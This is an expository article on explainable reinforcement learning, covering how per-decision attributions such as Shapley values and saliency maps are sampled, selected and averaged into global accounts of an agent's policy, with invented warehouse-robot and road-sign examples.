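# Building a global account of an agent's policy from per-decision explanations

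## Policies, explanations of single decisions, and global accounts

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, steers a car or runs the compressors in a factory. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, and in many current systems that rule is a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to read. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such policies understandable. Many of their methods explain one decision at a time, for example by identifying which sensor readings led the agent to brake. A global account describes how the agent behaves across a range of situations.

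One way to build a global account is to explain many single decisions and combine the explanations. Combining them is an inference, and its conclusion can be wrong even when every explanation is right.

### The agent and its policy

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how one state follows another, and a reward for each step. A state s is the situation at one decision, described by features such as position, speed or battery charge. The agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy π gives each action a probability, π(s, a).

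A rollout is a record of one run of the policy in its environment. The visited-state distribution describes how often each state occurs across many rollouts. It depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, an agent that never turns left won't reach states that require a left turn.

The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards sometimes discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

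The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Many agents learn estimates of these values and take the action with the highest estimate.

Q-values also give a measure of how much a decision matters. State importance is the gap between the best and the worst action:

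I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a

*I Don’t Think So* (2021) gives the example of a car reaching its motorway exit. The state is important because staying on the motorway means a long detour. The formula measures how much the choice of action matters, which may not match what a person would want explained. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the formula to a small version of Pac-Man in which the agent has to eat food pellets. The states with high importance had Pac-Man right next to the food, because eating it and walking away lead to very different returns, but a player needs little guidance in those positions.

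### A warehouse robot

In a small invented example, a warehouse robot has three actions: go, stop and charge. Its rollouts contain 1,000 visited states of three kinds, and states of the same kind have the same Q-values.

| Kind of state | Number of states | Q(go) | Q(stop) | Q(charge) | Action taken | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 10 | 9 | 8 | go | 2 |
| Low battery | 80 | 0 | 5 | 10 | charge | 10 |
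| Close obstacle | 20 | −90 | 10 | 0 | stop | 100 |

In every state, the robot takes the action with the highest Q-value. The routine states make up 90% of its experience and have the lowest importance. The close-obstacle states make up 2% and have fifty times the importance of the routine ones, because going forward there causes a collision.

The table doesn't show which features the robot responds to. It might stop because a range sensor detects something nearby, or because it has learned to recognise an aisle where pallets usually stand. Both policies would produce the same 20 stops in these rollouts, but they would behave differently if somebody moved the pallets.

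### Explaining one decision

A local attribution scores how much each feature contributed to the agent's decision in a single state. The main methods differ in how they define that contribution.

Gradient methods measure how strongly the policy's output reacts to a very small change in a feature. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, did this for an agent that controls industrial air compressors. For feature j in state s their score is

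g_j(s) = |∂π(s) / ∂s_j|

where π(s) is the control command. A high score for tank pressure means that a slight rise in pressure would noticeably change the command. The restriction to slight changes matters. If the warehouse robot heads for its charger once the battery falls below 20%, the gradient for battery charge can be zero at 60%, although the battery will decide the robot's action an hour later.

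Perturbation methods make a larger change and measure how the policy's output responds. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a well-known version for Atari-playing agents. This version blurs a small patch of the screen, records how much the policy's output changes, and repeats this across the image. Other versions hide whole objects. A saliency map shows these changes in output as a heat map over the screen.

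Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the output score among the neurons that fed into it, keeping the total constant, until the score reaches the pixels. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, preferred it because its maps are sharper than gradient maps and because it needs less computation than perturbation, which runs the network many times for each image. They also repeated their main results with the other methods. That was a sensible precaution, since different methods can produce different maps for the same decision and no ground truth exists to settle which is right. (Whether people draw sound conclusions from such maps is a further doubt.)

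Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Let F be the set of n players and let v(C) be what a group C achieves without the rest. The share of player i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all groups C that leave out i. The second bracket is the difference i makes on joining the group. The first is a weight, chosen so that φ_i equals i's average contribution when the players arrive one after another in random order. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third. The small party has as much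 voting power as the large ones.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between everyone taking part and no one.
- Linearity: in a weighted sum of two games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of the shares in the separate games.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
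- Nullity: a player who never adds anything gets zero.

To explain a policy, Beechey and colleagues treat the features of a state as the players and the probability of an action as the proceeds. This requires v(C), the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in C, which the policy does not specify. In their example, a self-driving car turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance of its destination. If the car would choose at random without the direction, direction gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and distance gets 0. If instead either piece of information alone would be enough for it to turn right, each gets 0.25. The car acts identically in both cases when it sees the full sign, so the attribution depends on an assumption about what the agent would do with less information.

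Their own proposal is to average the policy over the visited states that match the known features:

v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S agrees with s on the features in C ]

The route in the example has two junctions. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. Under this definition, direction and distance each get 0.25 at both junctions, even if the car follows the arrows and never uses the distance. This happens because either feature alone is enough to predict the turn on this route, and the method credits a feature for being informative whether or not the policy uses it. The main alternative fills in the missing features independently of the known ones. It gives an unused feature zero, but it has to query the policy about signs that do not exist on the route, such as one that points right and reads 2 miles.

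A Shapley explanation of one decision depends on an assumption about many other states. If the car starts driving different routes, its attributions at the same junction can change even though the network has not.

Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute, because with n features the formula runs over 2ⁿ groups and each group needs an average over states. Beechey and colleagues put the feasible limit of exact calculation at about the size of their Minesweeper example, a four-by-four board with 16 features and roughly 175,000 states. For larger problems, the values have to be estimated. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) does this by training a second model that estimates the Shapley values of any state directly, which spreads the computation over all states.

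### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

An attribution also needs a target, and Beechey and colleagues distinguish three. Behaviour is what the agent does, for instance the probability that it turns right. An outcome is what follows from its actions, which they measure as expected return. A prediction is an estimate of that outcome by the agent or an observer. Each target has its own v(C). For outcomes, v(C) is the expected return when the agent knows only the features in C in the state being explained, but all features in every other state. For predictions, it is the best estimate of the return that an observer could make from only the features in C, while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

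The car example shows how much a policy, explanations of its single decisions, and a global account of it can differ. The car loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, left and right lead to routes of equal length. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each figure in the table applies to both direction and distance.

| Sign | Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: estimated return |
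|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the return, because both routes are equally good. It still lowers the estimated return, because it shows that the car is far from its destination. The sign's attribution is therefore positive for the turn, zero for the return and negative for the estimated return, and all three are correct.

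Tic-Tac-Toe gives a starker case. The agent plays X, and both it and its opponent play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is zero from every position. In the position that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the opponent's two marks are in line, and the agent must take the bottom-centre square or lose. When they attribute the outcome, the opponent's two squares get the highest scores, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. When they attribute the prediction, all nine squares get exactly zero, because the prediction is a draw whatever the squares contain.

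This matters in practice because several earlier studies applied SHAP, a popular software package for approximating Shapley values, to an agent's value function, the part that estimates returns. They therefore explained the agent's predictions rather than its behaviour. Someone who summarised such attributions from a thousand Tic-Tac-Toe positions would conclude that the agent ignores the board, which would be an absurd description of how it plays even though every attribution was correct. Beechey and colleagues also warn more generally that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning, and that any causal interpretation of them needs to be tested separately.

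### What a global account adds

In explainable AI generally, *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes local from global explanations by where they are valid. A local explanation holds near one or a few given inputs, while a global one holds over the whole input space. For a policy, covering the whole input space is often unnecessary because it includes situations that never arise. It is more useful to define a global account of a policy as a description that holds across a stated range of states.

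Suppose an engineer explains 50 of the warehouse robot's 1,000 decisions and writes, "It goes, unless the battery is low or an obstacle is close." This account also covers the other 950 decisions, and future ones too unless the engineer limits it. Covering unexplained decisions makes the account useful, but the 50 explanations cannot guarantee that it is right about them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) finds this weakness in methods that summarise a policy by clustering states. These methods often start from a limited set of trajectories and typically lack a formal way to check how well the summary applies to new situations.

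The most direct form of global account is a set of aggregate scores. Bezold and colleagues combined attributions over many states and concluded that system pressure and the demand forecast dominate their compressor agent's decisions, while readings from individual compressors are secondary. Beylier and colleagues summed the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the paddle in Pong, and averaged the totals over 50 images. These scores are compact, but they depend on the averaging method, and some methods make Shapley values cancel to zero.

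A strategy summary shows examples of an agent's behaviour. People cannot watch the agent in every state, so a program picks a few clips, and viewers have to generalise from them. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) present an algorithm that selects clips by state importance. Participants judged agents' capabilities more accurately from its summaries than from baseline summaries.

Distillation produces a surrogate policy, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the original. Because it specifies an action for every state, its claims are the most definite of these forms. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the original on a stated set of states. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even when fidelity is reasonable, the explanation is still the approximate model and not the original policy. The last form is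 a written description, like the engineer's sentence. *From Actions to Words* (2025) addresses such textual summaries and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

All of these are post-hoc, meaning they describe a policy that already exists. *TREX* (2026) contrasts them with intrinsic methods, which build the agent as a readable tree or program. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys and counted 192 papers that explain whole policies and 105 that explain single actions. These counts may overstate how well developed global explanation is, because 54 of the 88 works on interpretable policies that Saulières lists, in a selection ending in 2024, learn a readable policy from the start. Only six of the 29 works on policy summaries use SHAP, and there is little research on the step from single attributions to a general description.

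Rachum and colleagues also question whether an explanation should cover the whole policy. A warehouse robot may stack boxes well but rush towards other robots and swerve at the last moment, and an account of everything it does would make that habit hard to notice. A single decision can be too narrow to explain. They imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10% of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, and the fault exists only across many requests. They therefore define a behaviour as a number m(π), computed from the policy's action probabilities, that measures how strongly the policy shows a given pattern. Their practical examples average over a fixed set of observations. For the robot in the table, one such measure is the average probability of "go" over the 20 close-obstacle states. Its value is 0, which an engineer with access to the policy can confirm without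 explaining any individual decision.

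## Choosing which decisions to explain

The engineer in the warehouse example explained 50 of the robot's 1,000 recorded decisions, and her account depends on which 50 she picked. If all of them came from routine states, she would wrongly conclude that the robot always goes, even though every explanation was correct.

An analyst can take states from the agent's own runs, runs of another policy, runs that start in altered conditions, or a deliberate search for failures. Which claims she can support about the policy depends on which of these sources she uses.

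| Source of states | What the engineer can claim | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own runs | How often the agent does something, in conditions like those of the runs | What it does in rare states and in states it avoids |
| Another policy's runs | What the agent does in reachable states that it seldom enters | How often it would get there |
| Altered starting conditions | How the agent responds to a stated change | Whether the change ever happens in use |
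| Deliberate search | That a behaviour exists | How common it is, unless she corrects for the search |

### What a random sample misses

A random sample from the agent's own runs follows the visited-state distribution, so proportions in the sample estimate proportions in the agent's experience. The drawback is that rare states are rare in the sample too. Close-obstacle states make up 2% of the robot's experience, so a single random draw misses them with probability 0.98. Fifty independent draws all miss them with probability

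0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The engineer therefore has a 36% chance of writing her account without having seen the robot avoid a collision. She would need to draw 149 states for a 95% chance of including at least one in which it avoids a collision.

In practice she doesn't know the 2%, and has to reason from what she did not see. Suppose a behaviour is absent from n independent samples. The usual 95% upper bound on its rate p is the value at which so clean a sample would have had only a 5% chance:

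(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a behavior doesn't appear in 50 sampled decisions, it could still occur in about 6% of all decisions. If it doesn't appear in 1,000, it could still occur in about 0.3%. At the lower rate, a robot that makes 10,000 decisions a day could show the behavior about 30 times a day.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, ran into this limit with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. Their median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. At that rate, 300,000 random episodes, roughly as many as its training took, would have about a 6.5% chance of containing no falls.

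These calculations assume independent samples, but consecutive states in a run are strongly dependent on each other. The robot's 20 close-obstacle states might all come from one encounter in which it waited 20 time steps for a forklift to move, and the 2% figure would then be based on a single event.

Statisticians have the same trouble with exam questions that share a reading passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which concerns tests of language models, recommends standard errors that account for such clusters. If scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation. If they are uncorrelated, every question counts. A rough conversion for n states in runs of length m, with correlation ρ between states of the same run, is

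effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 states from 20 runs of 50, a within-run correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about 170, and perfect correlation reduces it to 20. The run is often the safer unit to count, because separate runs are usually independent. If none of 20 runs contains the behaviour, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than about 14% of runs. (The 3/n shortcut gives 15%, which is slightly too high because the sample is small.) This is much weaker than "fewer than 0.3% of states", but her data support it. With so few runs, she should also compute error bars carefully. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using standard intervals based on the central limit theorem for fewer than a few hundred data points, and uses a Bayesian model for clustered data instead.

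For a fixed number of explanations, then, one random state from each of 50 runs is worth more than 50 states from one run.

Language model researchers have tried to forecast behaviours too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the probability that each test query elicits the behaviour and extrapolates from the highest of these to much larger numbers of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast on 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. However, the queries were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so a random split probably put paraphrases of the same original in both sets. The approach could also work for a stochastic policy, because its probability of choosing "go" near an obstacle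 can be measured even in states where it stopped. A deterministic policy's action probabilities are all zero or one, so if the behaviour never occurs in the sample, there is no variation from which to extrapolate.

### States the agent does not reach by itself

More runs of the same kind cannot show what the policy does in states that it avoids or that its training environment never produced. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. An agent was rewarded only for touching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. "It goes to the coin" and "it goes right" describe those runs equally well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

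*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides states into three groups. On-policy states are those the agent reaches with more than some small probability when it follows its own policy. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would reach. Unreachable states are valid under the environment's rules, but no policy can reach them from the usual start.

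The researchers studied agents that play Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding five enemies. To produce off-policy states, they either let the agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced 10 or 20 random actions, or had it take over a game started by a human or a differently trained agent. To produce unreachable states, they built their own version of the game so they could remove or shift enemies, add a segment, fill some segments in advance, or move the player's starting position.

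Small changes to the game greatly reduced the agent's reward. In one example, filling a single segment in advance cut the reward by an order of magnitude, even though it brought the agent closer to finishing the level. After changes to the segments or the starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often ended the game without covering even one segment. The altered games were not much harder in themselves, since agents trained on pre-filled segments reached 77% of the normal reward and agents trained on random starting positions reached 90%.

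In their measurements, the agent's estimates of its future reward had small errors in both directions during ordinary play, but were always too high in off-policy and unreachable states. State importance relies on the same kind of estimate, so importance rankings, including those used to choose clips, may be least trustworthy in unfamiliar states.

Failures in states that the agent can't reach in the simulator can matter if the environment where it is used differs from the simulator. Moving a pallet or a coin, for example, may make a state routine that was impossible in training. An engineer who reports such a failure should name the change that produced it, but she has no basis for estimating how often it will happen.

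Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, take a middle course. They pause the agent at a random point in a run, let an exploration policy steer it somewhere unusual, then hand control back and record what the agent does. Every state they show is reachable, because valid actions led to it.

They tested this with online workers and a small world of four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. After watching ten clips, participants saw the start of a run in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations was the agent's, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Participants were right 4% of the time after watching random clips from the training room, 15% after clips of the decisions the agent was most certain about, and 36% after clips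 that began in unusual states.

Participants who saw only ordinary clips did far worse than chance, so the clips had misled them. One of the wrong continuations came from a policy that always succeeded, and the researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. The varied clips removed that false impression, but participants who saw them were only about as accurate as chance. Each condition had only ten participants, and the three kinds of clip made no significant difference in a second task, where participants predicted whether the agent would succeed.

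### Searching for failures

When a behaviour is rare and harmful, an engineer can search for it directly. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

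Random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to find the humanoid's first failure, while this method took 33. For a simulated racing car, the median dropped from 1,000 to 5. The method assumes that the weak agent and the finished one fail in related ways. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor has no examples of it.

A sample found by searching for particular states doesn't reflect how often states or actions occur. Suppose the warehouse engineer explains ten obstacle states, ten low-battery states and ten routine states. The robot stops in a third of her sample but in only 2% of its experience. She can correct for this by weighting each state by its kind's share of the robot's experience divided by that kind's share of the sample. An obstacle state gets a weight of 0.02 ÷ ⅓ = 0.06, a low-battery state 0.24 and a routine state 2.7. The weighted share of stops is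 then 10 × 0.06 ÷ 30, or 2%.

Uesato and colleagues used this technique, called importance sampling, to estimate failure rates:

estimated rate = (1/n) Σ [ p(xₜ) / q(xₜ) ] cₜ

Here xₜ is the starting condition of episode t, p is its probability in the environment, q is its probability under the search, and cₜ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise. Getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000. The estimate is unbiased only if the search gives some chance to every condition that can cause a failure. If it almost never tries some of them, a limited sample will often underestimate the rate.

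Without data from training, a tester needs other clues about where an agent might fail. Reward provides little guidance for a well-trained agent, as Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In a common pole-balancing task, for example, every successful run earns exactly the same reward. Their method starts from conditions that make the task hard, such as a high initial speed, and places each further test far from the earlier ones. It spreads the tests evenly because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. The method cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing. Some agents' failures formed solid blocks in the space of starting conditions, which the focus on difficulty finds well, while others were isolated points that only the even spread was likely to hit.

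A failure also needs checking before it goes into an account, because the test may be impossible to pass. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which builds tests for instruction-following agents, pairs each test with a reference solution and validates the test before the agent attempts it.

### Picking a few explanations that cover many features

The engineer's pool of states may yield more explanations than anyone will read. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposes submodular pick, a method for choosing among them. The paper is better known for LIME, an attribution method that randomly removes parts of an input, queries the model on the resulting variants, and fits a simple linear model, giving the most weight to variants close to the original.

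Submodular pick begins with a matrix W that has a row for each state and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's attribution in state i, without its sign. Each feature gets an overall weight

I_j = √( Σᵢ W_ij )

and the coverage of a set V of states is the total weight of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ I_j × [ 1 if W_ij > 0 for some i in V, otherwise 0 ]

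Finding the set of at most B states with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so a greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the state that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a state adds less the more features the set already covers. The greedy set therefore has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Here is an invented example with six of the robot's states, where 1 means that a feature appears in the explanation.

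| State | Destination | Load | Battery | Charger distance | Range sensor | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 | chosen |
| Routine B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.15 | 0 |
| Routine C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Low battery A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Low battery B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Close obstacle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
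| Weight I_j | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |

The first pick is Routine A, which ties with Routine B. The other routine states then add nothing, and the second pick is Low battery B. With a budget of two, the engineer covers 5.56 of a possible 6.56 but doesn't see the obstacle, because the range sensor appears in only one explanation and so has a low weight. A third pick would include the obstacle.

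Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick on text classifiers. They showed people six documents with explanations and asked which of two classifiers would work better on new data. People did better when submodular pick chose the documents than when the documents were random. In simulations, its advantage was greatest when the user saw few examples. These tests did not involve policies, whose states come in sequences and whose rare decisions may matter most.

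The objective also leaves gaps that a larger budget may not fill. It counts a feature as covered after one appearance, however the policy uses it. If the robot goes to its charger when the battery is low and drives past when it is full, both explanations cover "battery", so the second adds no coverage. The objective ignores combinations of features for the same reason. Dense attributions cause a different problem. LIME limits each explanation to a few features, but gradients and Shapley values are rarely exactly zero, so the explanation of a single state could cover every feature unless the engineer sets a threshold.

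A selection that covers the features may still not cover the states. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) measured how far apart the selected examples were. Examples chosen by submodular pick were slightly more spread out than random ones in their explanations (0.63 against 0.60) but less spread out in their feature values (3.20 against 3.75). *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses a definition of coverage better suited to a global account. It counts a case as covered if at least one selected explanation predicts the model's output there within a set tolerance, and it found that small sets of explanations could cover nearly as much as the full collection.

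Submodular pick saves the reader time but doesn't reduce computation, because it needs an explanation of every state before it can choose. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this computational demand a major challenge. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. At that speed, explaining the robot's 1,000 states would take about a week.

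### How far one explanation reaches

The engineer could use fewer explanations if she knew which other states each one applies to. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) calculates this for deterministic policies in environments with discrete features. It defines the distance between two states as the sum of the differences in their numerical features, plus one for each categorical feature that differs. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is one.

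The robustness region of a state is the set of states that can be reached from it through neighbouring states without the policy's action changing. The minimal counterfactuals are the closest states in which the policy acts differently. The algorithm finds both by searching outward from the original state and querying the policy at each state it visits. If the action is the same as in the original state, it adds the visited state to the region and queues its neighbours. If the action differs, it records the visited state as a counterfactual and does not queue its neighbours. The search ends when the queue is empty. The results are exact because the algorithm queries the policy itself rather than an approximation.

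Elashkin and Grumberg applied this to a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid, a task with 500 states. They compared the policy before training, halfway through and at the end.

| Situation | Untrained | Halfway | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger | Drives into a wall, region of 9 | Picks up, region of 3 | Picks up, region of 3 |
| Taxi must drive to the passenger | not reported | Drives the wrong way, region of 1 | Drives the right way, region of 125 |

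In the pickup case, the three states differ only in the passenger's destination, which doesn't matter for the pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step correctly changes the action. In the driving case, the trained policy heads south across a quarter of all states. The researchers conclude that regions shrink with training for actions that need precision and grow for general navigation, but two starting states are weak evidence for a trend.

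A region's size means little without knowing the task. A region of three states was right for a pickup, and the untrained policy had a larger one. In a second environment, an empty six-by-six grid, the method did reveal something that reward had not. The agent moved forward at one position, but the region for that decision contained only two states, and one cell further up the agent turned instead.

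A region can also include states that never occur, because the search moves between similar states rather than along possible routes. About a fifth of the taxi's 500 states are unreachable. The result also depends on how the user divides the state into features. With raw pixels, the neighbours would have little meaning.

The exact search is impractical for large regions because it visits every state in the region and along its boundary. A shortened version stops once it has found all the closest counterfactuals, so it doesn't find the region's full extent. The number of states it must search still grows quickly with the distance to those counterfactuals. With 20 numerical features, up to 841 states lie within two steps of the starting point, and up to about 980,000 within five.

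An agent can also take the same action for different reasons. The taxi may drive south in one state to fetch a passenger and in another to deliver one, so the explanation for one state may not apply to the other. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar et al., 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for the largest box around an example in which the explanation predicts the model's output to within a set error. The algorithm samples points in a box, doubles the box if the explanation is accurate enough at all of them, and shrinks it otherwise.

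If a fraction p of the box violates the limit, Q random queries all miss the violation with probability at most e^(−Qp), so a small violation can go undetected even after many queries. In one test with ten features, a version of the method that used only ten queries per box certified a half-width of 0.142 when the correct value was 0.1. With enough queries, reusing explanations inside their certified boxes can save work. On a credit dataset with 23 features, this took less than 20% of the queries that LIME needed to explain every case separately.

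## Averaging attributions across states

After explaining the agent's decision in each chosen state, the engineer has a table of scores with a row for each state and a column for each feature. The simplest way to turn the table into a global account is to average each column and rank the features by their averages. The ranking depends on which kind of average she uses, and one natural choice gives every feature an average of zero, whatever the policy.

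### From a table of scores to a ranking

Let φᵢ(s) be the attribution of feature i in state s, and let N be the number of states. The signed mean keeps the plus and minus signs, while the mean absolute value drops them:

signed mean = (1/N) Σ φᵢ(s)

mean absolute value = (1/N) Σ |φᵢ(s)|

Suppose the warehouse robot has two features, a battery reading (low or not) and a range reading (obstacle close or not). The engineer computes Shapley values for the probability that the robot goes, and fills in missing features with values from the visited states that match the known features.

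| Kind of state | Share of states | Battery reading | Range reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | +0.080 | +0.020 |
| Low battery | 8% | −0.909 | +0.009 |
| Close obstacle | 2% | +0.039 | −0.939 |
| Signed mean | | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | 0.145 | 0.038 |

In the low-battery row, for example, the battery's score is the average of two changes in the probability of "go". With no information, the probability is 0.9, its average over all states, and a low battery reading reduces it to 0, a change of −0.9. If the range reading comes first, the probability starts at 0.918 and the battery reading again reduces it to 0, a change of −0.918.

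The signed means are useless here because positive and negative scores cancel. The mean absolute values avoid this but don't show whether a low battery makes the robot more or less likely to go. They also mix the strength of an effect with how often it occurs. The battery reading ranks almost four times as high as the range reading, mainly because the robot has a low battery four times as often as it meets an obstacle. When an obstacle is close, the range reading matters as much as the battery reading does when the battery is low. An engineer who used this ranking to decide which sensor to maintain would put the range sensor second, although the robot loses 100 points for driving on near an obstacle and only 10 for driving on with a low battery.

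Averaging attributions separately for each action keeps the direction of each feature's effect. Over the states in which the robot stops, the range reading has a mean attribution of −0.939 for "go" and the battery reading has a mean of +0.039. To compute these means, the engineer has to explain the probability of an action, not the number that represents it in the software. If go is 0, stop is 1 and charge is 2, the average of going and charging would be stopping. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, reject such sums of discrete actions as meaningless. Means per action still merge different reasons for the same action, as when a taxi drives south to fetch one passenger and later to deliver another.

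She can also average by region, for example over all states with a battery below 20%. This separates the taxi's two reasons if she thinks to divide the states by whether a passenger is on board. If she draws the boundaries badly, opposite effects cancel inside a region. She can cluster the attributions to find regions without choosing them in advance. None of these averages shows how features combine, as in a rule that applies only when the battery is low and the aisle is clear.

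Researchers still use mean absolute values. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) computed them for 16 features of three agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, using 1,000 episodes per agent. One agent always took the same action, and all its scores were negligible. This is correct because no feature changed what it did, but a ranking that omitted the size of the scores would still put some feature first. The features were unnamed outputs of an image-processing network, so a high rank didn't correspond to anything a player could point to on the screen. Other researchers skip the average and plot each feature's score over an episode, as Saulières describes. This keeps the order of events, but the reader has to generalise from the plots.

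### Why the signed mean is zero

The zeros in the robot's table are not a coincidence. Beechey and colleagues proved that they occur for any policy, any feature and any given action, provided that the engineer averages over the visited-state distribution and fills in missing features from that same distribution. With this filling, the value v_s(C) of a group of features C in state s is the action's average probability over the visited states that match s on C. The average of v_s(C) over all visited states is

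E[ v_s(C) ] = E[ π(S, a) ]

This is the law of total expectation. Splitting the states into groups, averaging within each group, and then averaging the results weighted by group size gives the overall average. The right-hand side does not contain C, so knowing more features changes the probability of the action in individual states but not its average across states. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences v_s(C ∪ {i}) − v_s(C), and each difference averages to E[π(S, a)] − E[π(S, a)] = 0.

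The road-sign example shows this with four groups of features. The car passes each sign once per trip, so each state has probability 0.5. The table gives the probability of turning right.

| Features known | First sign: right, 10 miles | Second sign: left, 2 miles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

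Direction gets a score of ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = +0.25 at the first sign and ½[(0 − 0.5) + (0 − 0)] = −0.25 at the second. Distance gets the same scores. The two signs occur equally often, so both features average zero, even though the car needs at least one of them to follow its route.

The proof also applies to predictions if the estimated return replaces the action's probability. The car's prediction scores cancel because its expected return is 8 at the first sign and 9 at the second, which are equally far below and above the average.

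Beechey and colleagues explain the result by the efficiency condition, under which the scores in each state add up to the action's probability minus its average. Efficiency alone doesn't prove the result, because it only makes the total over all features average zero. The battery could still average +0.1 and the range sensor −0.1. The same applies to SHAP values, which add up to a model's output minus its average output (*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, 2026). The law of total expectation makes each feature's average zero.

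If an engineer's signed means computed in this way aren't zero, the cause is sampling error, approximation error or a mismatch between the states she averaged over and the states she used for filling. For example, if she fills in features from all 1,000 states but averages over ten states of each kind, the battery's signed mean is −0.263 and the range reading's is −0.303. These values depend on her choice of equal numbers, and both return to zero if she weights each kind by its share of the robot's experience. Beechey and colleagues suggest that other distributions, such as one concentrated on especially important states, may still give meaningful summaries.

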